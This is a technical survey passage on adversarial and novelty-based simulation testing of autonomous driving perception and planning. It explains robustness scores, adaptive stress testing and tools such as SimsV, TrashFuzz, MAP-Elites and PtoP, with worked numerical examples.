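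In traffic simulation, the adversary is another road user. The test program may steer a van to cut in sharply, or time a pedestrian's first step to leave the car under test as little room as possible. This mainly tests prediction and planning. It tests perception only if the simulator renders the other road user for the car's sensors, which Ebadi and colleagues' simulator did not do.

An optimiser can also search ordinary conditions in which nobody is hostile. It varies the rain, the light, the pedestrian's coat or the position of a parked car within normal ranges, as HazGT's genetic algorithm does. If the simulator produces sensor data, this tests perception too. This kind of adversarial testing is the most relevant to everyday safety because these conditions occur on the road without anyone deliberately creating them.

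*Safety2Drive* separates attacks from "natural corruptions" such as snow, fog and sensor noise, and its results show how much weather alone can degrade detection. When a pedestrian suddenly crossed, the detection score of YOLOv5, a camera detector, fell from 0.883 on clean images to 0.306 in rain and 0.072 in snow. The score of PointPillars, a lidar detector, stayed at 0.62 in rain and snow but fell to 0.254 in fog. Li and colleagues applied these corruptions at preset strengths, whereas an adversarial search would adjust the strengths.

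### A score that falls below zero

Many tools guide the search with a robustness score, written ρ, which measures the margin by which a run meets a requirement. Suppose the car must always stay more than one metre from the pedestrian. If d(t) is their distance at time t, the score is

ρ = minimum over t of (d(t) − 1 m)

A run scores +2.5 if the car's closest approach is 3.5 metres and −0.6 if it is 0.4 metres. A negative score means that the car violated the requirement.

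The same idea works for perception. If the detector has to report the pedestrian before the car is 44 metres away, as in the test with the black coat, the score is

ρ = distance at first detection − 44 m

A first detection at 52 metres scores +8, and one at 38 metres scores −6.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains how to build such scores from requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The combined score for two requirements is the smaller of their scores if both must hold, and the larger if either is enough. The units matter because a shortfall of six metres outweighs one of half a second, even if the half-second is more dangerous. Testers can rescale the values, but they first need to know the range of each.

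Falsification means finding any scenario x in the allowed space X for which the score is negative. The usual approach is to minimise the score:

x* = arg min ρ(f(x)), for x in X

Here f(x) is the simulated run that scenario x produces. A positive minimum doesn't prove that the system is safe, because the program may have missed a lower value elsewhere.

The search also needs a score that changes as conditions get closer to causing a failure. If the pedestrian steps out 60 metres ahead and the detector reports her at once, the run scores +16 in dry weather, drizzle and moderate rain, so the program has no basis for choosing heavier rain over lighter rain. A better score for this purpose is the detector's lowest confidence in her minus the confidence threshold, because this can fall gradually as the rain gets heavier, long before the detector stops detecting her.

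### What the search program needs access to

A white-box method uses the internal workings of the system under test, while a black-box method only supplies inputs and observes outputs. Access to those internal workings often determines which search method a tester can use, since a supplier may not share its network.

| Search | How it chooses the next test | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
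| Gradient | Calculates which small change lowers the score fastest | The network's internals, plus a differentiable renderer if it changes the scene and not just the pixels | Can get stuck where every small change raises the score |
| Evolutionary | Keeps, mixes and alters the best scenarios | One score per run | Needs many runs |
| Bayesian | Fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks a point where the model predicts a low score or is very unsure | One score per run | The model tends to become unreliable with many parameters |
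| Reinforcement learning | Learns which disturbance to apply at each moment | Step-by-step control of the simulator, and often its state | Needs many runs and careful training |

For the five parameters of the crossing at dusk, a Bayesian search is a sensible choice if each run takes minutes, because a little calculation can avoid a simulation run. An evolutionary search suits fast simulators, since it can run a batch of simulations in parallel.

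Both become impractical when the program can change something in every frame. With ten possible disturbances per frame, a five-second run at ten frames a second has 10^50 possible sequences. A reinforcement-learning program can learn a rule instead of choosing a whole sequence in advance. For example, the rule "remove lidar points while the track is still new" would exploit the trial period of the *aUToTrack* tracker. However, the extra access can be inconvenient. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) write in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* that their earlier deep-learning version needed the system's internal state and a new run for every set of starting conditions.

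### The worst failure and the most likely one

Suppose a search of the crossing finds two failures. In both, the pedestrian steps out 60 metres ahead on a slippery road and is still in the car's path when the car arrives. The probabilities are invented for illustration and apply to a narrow band around each value. Distances are measured from the rear axle, as in the braking formula.

| | Cloudburst | Drizzle |
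|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 mm per hour (probability 0.001) | 2 mm per hour (0.05) |
| Sun | 6° below the horizon (0.02) | 1° below the horizon (0.05) |
| Coat reflectance | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.15 (0.2) |
| First detection | 9 m | 38 m |
| Robustness score | −35 | −6 |
| Impact speed | 50 km/h | about 18 km/h |
| Joint probability | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A program that minimises ρ returns the cloudburst, where the car hits the pedestrian before it starts to brake. But crossings in the drizzle are 500 times as common as crossings in such a cloudburst, so a developer who fixes only the worst case leaves the more common failure, in the drizzle, in place.

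Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated it on a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. AST looks for the sequence of disturbances x with the highest probability p(x) among those that end in failure. In the reinforcement-learning version, the program receives a reward at every step:

- 0 if the system has failed, which ends the run
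- log p(a) for a disturbance a, if the run is still going
- −α, a large penalty, if the run ends without a failure

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward ranks failures by how likely they are. With natural logarithms, the drizzle scores −7.6 and the cloudburst −13.8. The penalty has to be large because an uneventful crossing on a dry afternoon is far more likely than either and would otherwise score highest.

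Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied AST to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 11.17 m/s (about 40 km/h). The program controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements of position and speed. A run without a collision was penalized 10,000 points plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian, so the program could learn from near misses. It found collisions in all three versions of the scene by exploiting a simple driver model that ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that this is a planning flaw, and the test involved no detector.

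Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, adapted the method to perception. They took 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, and added simulated rain to the lidar data. The rain model removes some points, makes distances noisier and creates false returns from drops. A run counted as a failure if the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than two metres, or if the five most confident predictions of its path all ended more than 15 metres from its true position. They excluded failures that also occurred without rain.

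A smaller experiment on one vehicle gives an example of a "likely" failure. The program could delete lidar points from that vehicle, and each deleted point made the sequence nine times less likely. It deleted no points in the first frames, then deleted 15 from the front of the vehicle in a single frame. The detector's estimate of the vehicle's heading changed by almost 180°, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive in the opposite direction. An older attack method deleted points in every frame until the detector stopped detecting the vehicle.

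| Method, on all 123 scenes | Failure rate | Mean local disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack method | 69.1% | 8.1% |
| AST, heavy rain (20 to 40 mm per hour) | 51.2% | 0.04% |
| Random sampling, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.05% |
| AST, lighter rain (5 to 15 mm per hour) | 31.7% | 0.03% |
| Random sampling, lighter rain | 22.1% | 0.03% |

The attack found the most failures but needed local disturbances about 200 times as large. The comparison with random sampling is more informative because both methods used the same rain model. AST doubled the failure rate in heavy rain, but its advantage was much smaller in lighter rain.

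The failures AST finds depend on the probability model p. The joint probabilities for the crossing assume that rain, light and clothing are independent, but people may dress differently when it rains. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, and they suggest a more realistic model as future work. If the model gives a common movement a low probability, AST will be less likely to find failures that involve it.

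### SimsV: from missed pedestrians to collisions

A search for collisions can succeed without ever causing a perception error, so *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) divides the work into two stages. Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many altered inputs and watching for failures. The paper's tool, SimsV, first looks for scenes that Apollo's perception handles badly. The researchers then let the car drive on in some of those scenes to see what happens.

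SimsV starts with ten scenes, each with one randomly generated obstacle near the car. To make a new scene, it adds or removes an obstacle, swaps two, moves one by a metre, changes its speed or turns it by 90°. The SVL simulator then runs the scene for five seconds with Apollo 7.0 in control. For each of the 50 frames, SimsV compares the objects Apollo detects with the true list of objects. It keeps the new scene for further changes if the scene improves the score.

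Pham and colleagues tried two scores. One counts the obstacles that Apollo misses. The other counts the neurons in Apollo's networks that the new scene activates and the original scene didn't. This is closer to novelty-based testing, because a scene can score high without causing any error. Using the neuron score placed most obstacles to the left of the car and did not lead to more missed obstacles. Over 300 scenes, it raised the share of activated neurons in the lidar network only from 81% to 83%.

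They ran 300 scenes with the camera alone, 300 with lidar alone and 600 with both, half of these for each score. Even with both sensors, the median recall under the neuron score was 0.6, so in half the scenes Apollo missed at least 40% of obstacles on average. (The paper's text gives 60%, a misreading of its figure.) In the median scene, Apollo detected cars in 80% of frames but pedestrians in only 30%. These results describe Apollo's output after tracking and sensor fusion, so the missed obstacles were also missing from the planner's input.

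For the second stage, Pham and colleagues selected scenes in which the errors were numerous, close to the car and near its path, and ran them for up to 45 seconds. They report 11 scenes with bad outcomes, although the cases they describe add up to 13: eight collisions, one stop for an object that wasn't there, and four drives that ended in the wrong place. In one collision, Apollo turned left into a deer that it never detected in the intersection. Apollo did not crash when a pedestrian of normal height replaced the deer, which is good evidence that the missed detection caused the collision.

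Another collision shows the effect of unstable detection. Apollo first planned a path that accounted for a pedestrian, then lost her for a few frames and planned a new path without her. During the four seconds before the crash, it detected her in 45% of frames, and reliably only in the last half-second. Other cases also involved the planner, which sometimes chose a path very close to a pedestrian.

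### Bins, benches and a red light

*Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also tests Apollo 7.0 in SVL, but its tool, TrashFuzz, moves only roadside objects such as bins, benches, trees and hydrants. The paper presents this as an attack, though a refuse collector could create the same layouts by accident.

To keep layouts realistic, TrashFuzz applies 12 rules based on guidelines from Singapore's road and parks authorities and three waste companies. For example, trees must be at least three metres from a lamp post, and bins must not block the road and must stand half a metre apart. Of 10,000 random layouts with one object, 56% obeyed every rule, but with seven objects only 1.6% did. TrashFuzz checks the rules before it starts the simulator, so it doesn't waste runs on invalid layouts.

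The score is the robustness of Apollo's driving against 24 Chinese traffic laws. Many laws can be broken in several ways, so the tool splits them into 82 "violation goals" and drops each goal from the search once Apollo has committed that violation. To choose the next layout, it changes each object in turn, runs every variant and divides the change in robustness by the size of the change to the object. This estimates the gradient without access to Apollo's networks, but requires one extra run per object.

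TrashFuzz made Apollo break 15 of the 24 laws. In most cases, the car hesitated or didn't move on. Apollo mistook bins for pedestrians or bicycles and waited for them, and it sometimes detected two neighbouring bins as one vehicle. In the most dangerous case, an arrangement of bins overloaded the traffic-light recognition, and Apollo treated a red light as green. Sun and colleagues reproduced each problem at least three times and ran Apollo on a separate machine from the simulator. Whether an overload occurs still depends on computing power, so a developer would need to repeat the red-light test on the car's own computer.

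With seven objects and up to 620 runs, TrashFuzz reached an average of 19.75 of the 82 violation goals over four repeats. Apollo reached seven of these goals on a street without added objects, so the objects account for about 13. An evolutionary search with the same objects and rules averaged 18.25. TrashFuzz had the higher average for every number of objects from one to seven, but individual repeats varied by several goals, so its advantage is small.

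### Adversarial scenes on video

Game-engine simulators produce images that look rendered, so a detector may fail for reasons mostly unrelated to the bins. Since 2025, several research groups have combined adversarial search with generators that produce realistic video.

Many of these generators use diffusion, in which a network starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible result remains. A tester can steer each step towards dangerous scenarios. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes several tools that do this for traffic. For example, DiffScene learns from natural driving data and adds safety-critical objectives, while AdvDiffuser uses a model that rewards collisions. These tools generate the movements of road users rather than camera images, so they cannot test a camera detector on their own.

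*Challenger* (2025) searches for adversarial manoeuvres by another vehicle and renders them as video. It refines the vehicle's path over several rounds, checks that the path is physically possible, and favours manoeuvres that are dangerous but that the video generator can still render well. The resulting videos significantly raised the collision rates of four end-to-end driving models (UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive). Manoeuvres found for one model often raised the collision rates of the others too. *SafeGen* (2026) instead inserts people and other vulnerable road users into real recordings of harmless drives. It is designed to test driving systems built on vision-language models, which process both images and text.

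*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) builds dangerous scenes using a distilled surrogate, a model trained to imitate the real planner, and shows them to the planner as realistic video. A surrogate can provide gradients that the real system doesn't expose. The paper also notes that adversarial examples transfer only partially between models, so a scene that makes the surrogate fail is only a candidate failure until the real planner has failed on it too.

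These videos are the most realistic adversarial tests so far, but they make it harder to tell why a model failed. If an end-to-end model steers into a van, it may have failed to recognise the van, recognised it but planned badly, or reacted to a flaw in the generated image. A useful control is to pass the original, harmless drive through the same video generator. If the model drives well on that video, a general flaw in the images is a less likely cause. Much of this testing, including the tests with *Challenger*, is open-loop, so a "collision" means that the planned path would have run into the other vehicle.

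### What the numbers measure

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the attack causes an error. This rate depends on how much the attacker may change the input, as the older method's 69.1% in the rain experiment shows, so it is almost meaningless without the size of the disturbance.

Testers often report the results of scenario searches as failures per test budget, such as collisions in 200 runs. This number depends on the search program as well as the car. If a new version of the software produces fewer collisions, it may be safer, or the search may have got stuck. Rerunning the old failures on the new version helps to show which, and so does a random search with the same budget. Lee also describes a differential version of AST, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another.

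Some tools in Zhong and colleagues' survey stop at the first failure, some look for the most severe one, and others collect as many as they can, so results from different tools are rarely comparable. Severity can mean the impact speed or the lowest robustness score.

None of these numbers is a failure rate in traffic. Suppose a search runs the crossing 200 times and 60 runs end in the drizzle failure. The failure rate in the test is 30%, but those conditions occur in one of every 2,000 crossings in the example's invented traffic. A better search program would raise the 30% without any change to the car. Similarly, the 51.2% in the rain experiment means that AST, with up to 2,000 iterations per scene, found a failing sequence of rain effects in about half of the scenes, not that the tracker fails half the time in heavy rain.

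A tester can correct for the search by weighting each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p is the scenario's probability in traffic and q is the probability that the program would choose it. An evolutionary search normally doesn't provide q, so its results can't be reweighted this way. Pham and colleagues also extended only the most suspicious scenes that SimsV generated. Some of the others might also have ended badly, so eleven bad outcomes in 1,200 scenes isn't the failure rate even for the generated scenes.

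### Implausible, unavoidable and repeated failures

Developers may dismiss adversarial failures as unrealistic, because an optimiser can produce scenes that would never happen unless it is constrained. Naturalness constraints, such as the rules for bins and trees, can exclude these scenes, but they take work to write, and Singapore's rules may not fit streets elsewhere. They also exclude some real dangers. For example, wind can blow a bin into the middle of the road, but TrashFuzz would reject that layout.

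A likelihood term, as used in adaptive stress testing (AST), is more flexible than a hard constraint because it penalizes unlikely scenes without excluding them. But it requires a probability model, and good data are scarcest for the rare conditions that matter most. It also steers the search away from rare but fatal failures. A tester with enough budget can search both with and without the term and keep the failures from each.

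The developer may also reply that nobody could have avoided the crash. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that AST tends to produce unavoidable crashes, since the easiest way to cause a collision is often to put a pedestrian directly in front of the car. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, they found a larger and more varied set of failures.

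A simple way to check whether perception contributed to a crash is to rerun the scenario with the true object list in place of the detector's output. If the car now stops in time, perception contributed, but if it still hits the pedestrian, better detection alone would not have helped. The check requires one more run per failure, and its result depends on the planner, because a poor planner may crash even with a perfect object list.

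An avoidability check can also exclude avoidable failures if it starts too late. At 50 km/h, the car can't stop for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. But at 25 km/h the braking formula gives a stopping distance of 17 metres, and a careful driver might have slowed down in the rain beside a row of parked cars. A check that begins when the pedestrian appears would remove this failure from the list, but starting it ten seconds earlier would keep the failure in. Excluding every crash that someone else caused would also remove avoidable ones, and Zhong and colleagues expect an ADS to avoid accidents where possible even when another driver is at fault.

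Failures that are plausible and avoidable may still be near-duplicates. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes how falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe or the most likely one. For example, sixty collisions in drizzle that differ only slightly in the reflectance of the pedestrian's coat probably result from one weakness in the detector. Adding a likelihood term to the search doesn't solve this, because scenarios similar to a likely failure are usually likely too. TrashFuzz avoids some repetition by dropping each violation goal once a test has produced that violation in Apollo, but this works only for kinds of failure defined in advance. Without such goals, the search has to use some of its simulation runs on scenarios that look less promising, and the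 tester has to decide how different two failures must be to count separately.

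## Novelty-based testing

Novelty-based testing scores a test by how much it differs from a reference set. An adversarial search has no basis for choosing the next test when every run gets the same score, but a novelty-based search can still select untested conditions, such as heavier rain. The tester has to choose a reference set and a way to measure distance from it, and both choices affect which dangers the search can find.

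### New relative to what?

Novelty is usually measured against earlier tests. Each new test joins this reference set, so a test's novelty by this measure falls as similar tests are run.

A tester can also compare a scene with the network's training data. An input that differs from those data is called out-of-distribution. Running more tests doesn't change this. If a detector was trained on summer recordings, snow is still out-of-distribution after a thousand simulated drives in snow, until the developer retrains the detector with snow data.

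Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, measures this kind of novelty inside the network. The tester records how strongly the neurons in a chosen layer respond to each training image, then does the same for the test image. One version of the measure divides two distances between these response patterns:

surprise = distance from the test image to the nearest training image of the class the network assigned / distance from that training image to the nearest one of any other class

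Suppose a network classifies an image as a pedestrian. The image is 6 units from the nearest training image of a pedestrian, which is 4 units from the nearest training image of a cyclist. The surprise is 6/4 = 1.5, so the new image is further from the pedestrian image than the pedestrian image is from the cyclist image. The measure suits networks that give each image a single label. It is harder to apply to detectors, because a tester would have to compute it for each bounding box, and a pedestrian the detector misses has no box.

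Novelty can also mean that the designers did not foresee the situation. This meaning matters most for SOTIF, because developers following ISO 21448 are expected to look for dangerous scenarios that nobody has identified. No formula measures this kind of novelty, so a person has to compare each failure with the designers' hazard list, which is the closest thing to a record of what they foresaw.

A test can be new in only one of these ways. If a tester rotates a road that has already been tested so that the car takes a bend facing the evening sun, a program that compares road shapes treats the bend as a duplicate. The designers also foresaw low sun and have it on their checklist. But if the sun was behind the car in all the training images, the glare and the missing shadow ahead of the car are out-of-distribution for a network that steers by camera. Klikovits, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2022)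 describe this problem for one such network, Dave2, in *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* They planned to analyse its roads twice, once with their original headings and once after rotating them so that their headings matched.

### Novelty search

Researchers developed novelty search largely on simulated robots and mazes. A program that rewards a robot for getting closer to the exit can leave it stuck in a dead end, while a program that rewards it for ending up somewhere new will eventually send it elsewhere. Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search*, give the usual score. A function b describes the behaviour in each run x as a short list of numbers, the behaviour vector, and the program keeps an archive of earlier vectors. The novelty of a run is its mean distance to the k nearest entries in that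 archive:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ distance(b(x), b(xᵢ)), summed over the k nearest xᵢ

After each batch, the highest scorers enter the archive, and the program alters them to make the next batch.

For the crossing at dusk, a tester could describe each run by two numbers, how many seconds late the detector first reports the pedestrian and how many times the tracker then loses her. Suppose the archive contains the runs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With k = 2, the program compares two new runs, (1, 1), in which the detector was a second late and the tracker lost her once, and (0, 3), in which the detector reported her on time but the tracker lost her three times.

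| New run | Score with the delay in seconds | Score with the delay in frames |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.0 | (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5 |
| (0, 3) | (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 | (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 |

With the delay in seconds, the run (0, 3) is more novel than (1, 1). Measuring the delay in frames, at ten frames a second, stretches the first axis tenfold and makes (1, 1) more than twice as novel as (0, 3), even though the car and the detector have not changed.

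Testers often rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, but the result then depends on the range they choose for each. *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how widely each feature varies in the data and for correlations between features, so changing seconds to frames doesn't affect it. However, a typical variation in one feature still counts as much as a typical variation in another, even if only one of them is relevant to safety.

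The score also depends on k. If the program archives (0, 3) and another run then produces the same vector, the distances to its two nearest neighbors are 0 and 2. The repeat therefore scores 1.0, as much as (1, 1), although it adds nothing new. With k = 1, it would score 0.

A similar problem arises when a tester scores a whole set of tests. Suppose 100 tests differ in one feature that runs from 0 to 1. If half are identical tests at 0 and half are identical tests at 1, the mean distance over all pairs is 0.5. If the tests are spread evenly, it is only about 0.33, so the set with two distinct tests looks more diverse than the set with a hundred. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) includes a score that avoids this:

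Q = (1/n) · Σ ln(1 + n · dᵢ)

where n is the number of tests and dᵢ is the distance from test i to its nearest neighbour. The evenly spread set scores about 0.70 and the set of duplicates scores 0. Adding a duplicate can never raise Q and often lowers it. Klikovits and colleagues want a measure that stays the same in that case, since a duplicate wastes a run but doesn't undo what the other tests have covered.

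### Keeping the worst failure in every cell

Pure novelty search doesn't account for how dangerous a scenario is. Quality-diversity search adds a measure of how bad each run is. In MAP-Elites, a well-known version, the tester picks a few features and divides their ranges into bands to form a grid called a feature map. The program picks a scenario already in the grid, alters it, runs it and works out which cell it belongs to. If the cell is empty, the program adds the new scenario. Otherwise it keeps whichever scenario, new or existing, has the worse outcome for the car.

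With ten bands for rain and ten for the height of the sun, the crossing has 100 cells. The cloudburst and drizzle failures from the adversarial search fall into different cells, so the program keeps both. The sixty near-identical drizzle collisions fall into one cell, so the program keeps only the worst. But two failures with different causes can share a cell, and the program then discards one of them.

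DeepJanus and DeepHyperion apply these ideas to lane keeping by testing steering networks on generated roads. DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella published in 2020, searches for pairs of nearly identical roads where the car stays in its lane on one and leaves it on the other. It keeps an archive of pairs that differ from each other, which together trace part of the boundary between safe and unsafe driving. DeepHyperion, which Zohdinasab and colleagues published a year later, places roads on a feature map whose axes include smoothness and complexity, so a developer can see which kinds of road cause failures.

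### Do different roads make a car drive differently?

A tool must run a test to compute a behaviour vector, but it can compare road shapes beforehand with almost no computation. Many tools therefore look for diverse roads and assume that these will produce diverse driving. Klikovits and colleagues registered a plan to test that assumption before they had any results, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

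The study used more than 97,000 roads from a competition for test generators, and records of two drivers following them in the BeamNG simulator. The roads had no traffic or obstacles. Each run was described by a behaviour vector of 20 numbers: the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of speed, acceleration, braking, steering and position in the lane. The study then drew random sets of roads, with planned sizes from 10 to 100, and compared the diversity of the road shapes in each set with the diversity of the driving.

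Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2026) published the completed study under the same title. It covers 53 measures of road diversity and finds a strong correlation with behavioural diversity. The best measure, a feature map, had a correlation of 0.95 and was among the least computationally demanding. This is good evidence that, for lane keeping on empty roads, testers who choose varied roads can expect varied driving. However, larger test sets tend to contain more of both kinds of diversity, which can inflate a correlation across sets of different sizes. The study also did not measure how often the driving failed.

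### New failures and old ones

A search can report many failures that developers already know about. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, measured how often this happens. The agents they tested, all trained by reinforcement learning, included one that parks a car, one that controls a walking robot, and one, called DonkeyCar, that steers around generated tracks using camera images. Their tool, DreamTest, trains a world model on the agent's training log. Given a new track, the model predicts how several drives would unfold and estimates the chance of a failure, so the search runs the real simulator only on the most promising tracks.

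Xu and colleagues count a failure as novel if its settings, rounded to four decimal places, don't match those of any failure in the training log. Each method had 50 simulator tests. On DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm that started from logged failures produced an average of 36.8 failures, of which 33.0 were exact replays of logged ones and only 3.8 were novel. When DreamTest instead ranked 3,000 newly sampled tracks and ran the top 50, it found 12.2 novel failures on average.

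By this definition, shifting a bend by a thousandth of a unit is enough to make a failure novel, so Xu and colleagues also grouped failures by how the car drifted from the centre of the road. The genetic algorithm's 3.8 novel failures covered an average of 1.1 groups, while the 12.2 failures from ranking covered 4.8. Xu and colleagues suggest that the world model was too accurate for the genetic algorithm, because the model identified the dangerous region around a known bad track so precisely that the search never left that region.

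The same experiment shows a weakness of any novelty score that ignores software versions. Xu and colleagues reran 5,162 of the logged tracks with the final version of the agent. It passed 227 tracks that an earlier version had failed, but failed 291 that were logged as passes. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since they ran each track only once. Even so, old tests can reveal new failures after an update, and a search that rewards only unfamiliar tests would skip those tests.

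### A hazard model with a repulsion term

Another way to combine danger and variety is to build both into the rule that updates a scenario. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for traffic scenes in CARLA with a tool called PtoP, which chooses where 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians start. A separate program then controls their movements.

PtoP first draws random candidate scenes and picks the one furthest from its nearest earlier scene. It then adjusts that scene with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), a statistical method that moves a group of points towards high values of a function while keeping them apart. Here the function is a hazard model, a small network that uses a road user's starting position to predict how dangerous its encounter with the car will be. The network learns from earlier runs, which are scored about 1 for a collision,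 about 0 for an uneventful encounter and in between for a near miss.

At each step, road user i moves in the direction

(1/N) · Σⱼ [ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) · τ · gⱼ + β · ∇k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ holds road user i's distance ahead of the car, sideways offset and heading, and N is the number of road users being moved. The vector gⱼ points in the direction in which the predicted hazard rises fastest for road user j. The kernel k is near 1 for two road users close together and near 0 for two far apart, and its gradient ∇k pushes neighbours away from each other. τ sets the strength of the attraction and β the strength of the repulsion. With τ at 5 instead of the usual 1, the attraction outweighed the repulsion and road users clustered in one place.

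The points in this formula are road users within one scene, so the repulsion prevents five cyclists from starting in the same spot. The first stage, not the repulsion, makes tests differ from one another, by picking scenes far from earlier ones.

PtoP's headline result is a rate of safety violations up to 27.68% higher, in relative terms, than an older tool's. Violations included collisions, crossing a solid line, running a red light and stopping for no reason. On one map, 23.06% of PtoP's runs with Apollo ended in a violation, against 18.06% for the older tool. A fairer baseline, which used random starting positions and the same program to control the traffic, gave 21.00% on that map. Across four maps, PtoP's rate was between two and four percentage points higher than with random starts, and the difference was statistically significant on two of them.

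### Perception or control

The word "failure" covers different things in these experiments, depending on what the driving software receives as input.

| Experiment | What the tests vary | What the driver works from | What a failure concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klikovits and colleagues, BeamNG.AI | Road shape | The exact road shape | Control |
| Klikovits and colleagues, Dave2 | Road shape | Camera images | Perception and control together |
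| Xu and colleagues, parking | Target slot, parked cars, starting position | Position and speed values | Control |
| Xu and colleagues, DonkeyCar | Road shape | Camera images | Perception and control together |
| Liang and colleagues | Starting positions of road users | Depends on the system tested | Mainly prediction and planning |

Sources disagree about whether BeamNG.AI, the driver that comes with the BeamNG simulator, uses camera images. Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, describe it as a neural network that steers from them. They used it to evaluate Deeper, a tool whose road model comes from DeepJanus. Klikovits and colleagues describe it as a rule-based program that plans its path from perfect knowledge of the road, and contrast it with the camera-driven Dave2. If Klikovits and colleagues are right, the failures that Deeper found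 were not perception failures.

Dave2 and DonkeyCar must perceive the road, but each is a single end-to-end network, so the tester can't easily tell whether a failure came from misjudging a bend or from steering badly. Liang and colleagues noticed one likely perception weakness in Autoware, an open-source ADS, which may fail to detect stationary or slow vehicles and then drive into the one in front. However, their search did not look for conditions that make vehicles hard to detect.

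Unlike HazGT, none of these searches varied rain, glare or dirt on the lens. SimsV's neuron score is the closest thing to a novelty-based test of a full perception system, and it did not lead to more missed obstacles.

### Can novelty find unknown dangers?

Novelty-based testing searches for situations nobody has tried. The argument for it is that dangers nobody has thought of must lie among these situations, so the search will find them. This assumes that the chosen features capture what matters, that the new inputs are valid, and that the system fails more often on new inputs than on familiar ones.

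#### The features capture what matters

The correlation of 0.95 supports this premise for lane keeping, since differences in road shape lead to differences in driving. It supports the premise less strongly for perception, because the study's behaviour vector includes steering and speed but no camera data. A detector could therefore miss a pedestrian on the pavement without changing any of the vector's 20 numbers.

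Features can also make equivalent tests look different. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) removes roads that lead to equivalent behaviour, arguing that replaying them adds little. It recommends choosing the remaining roads by how hard they are to drive rather than by how varied they look. The rotated bend shows the opposite error, in which two roads have the same shape but give the camera very different images.

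Le Tolguenec and colleagues use curiosity instead of hand-picked features. A network learns to predict what will happen next in a simulation, and the search rewards situations where the prediction is wrong. In their maze and robot experiments, this produced more diversity than MAP-Elites without requiring a predefined behaviour vector. The method could be harder to apply to a camera. The positions of individual raindrops are unpredictable however many rainy scenes the network is trained on, so a curiosity score might favour heavy rain indefinitely.

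#### The new inputs are valid

A search for distance tends towards extreme inputs, many of which are impossible. About half the roads produced by Frenetic, a successful road generator, are invalid because of problems such as bends that are too sharp. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024) describes Frenilla, a tool with added filters for bends, map boundaries and roads that cross themselves. Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues found no invalid roads in the tests Frenilla generated, but they point out that "too sharp" has no settled definition, so this result depends partly on where they set the limit.

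Validity is harder to check in traffic. Liang and colleagues showed 12 videos of their scenes to 30 experienced drivers and asked how realistic the other vehicles' movements were. The median rating was neutral or better for every video, which is modest support for the scenes' realism, but some drivers objected to vehicles that kept changing lanes. Plausibility constraints like those in adversarial testing would remove some of these scenes.

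For camera images, a surprise score can be just as high for a badly rendered pedestrian as for a real but unfamiliar one, because rendering flaws are also unlike anything in the training data.

#### New inputs fail more often

The parking experiment gives some support for this premise. Xu and colleagues built a set of tests with target slots absent from the training log and used it to compare how well several models could predict failures. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals the failure rate when a model ranks tests at random. One model did hardly better than chance on these slots, with an area of 0.045, which suggests that the parking agent failed in roughly 4% to 5% of the tests. The agent failed in 1.4% of tests like those it had trained on. For DonkeyCar, they chose the unfamiliar tracks by total curvature, so those tracks were harder as well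 as newer, and a higher failure rate there wouldn't show whether difficulty or novelty was responsible.

PtoP offers more support. Liang and colleagues replaced the stage that picks distant scenes with random choice, but kept the hazard model and the repulsion. Averaged over the four maps, the violation rate fell from 22.8% to 19.7%, about the same as with random starts and no SVGD (19.9%). Steering the search toward danger helped only when it started from scenes that were already spread out. Liang and colleagues did not test the spread-out scenes without SVGD, so it is unclear how much novelty would achieve alone.

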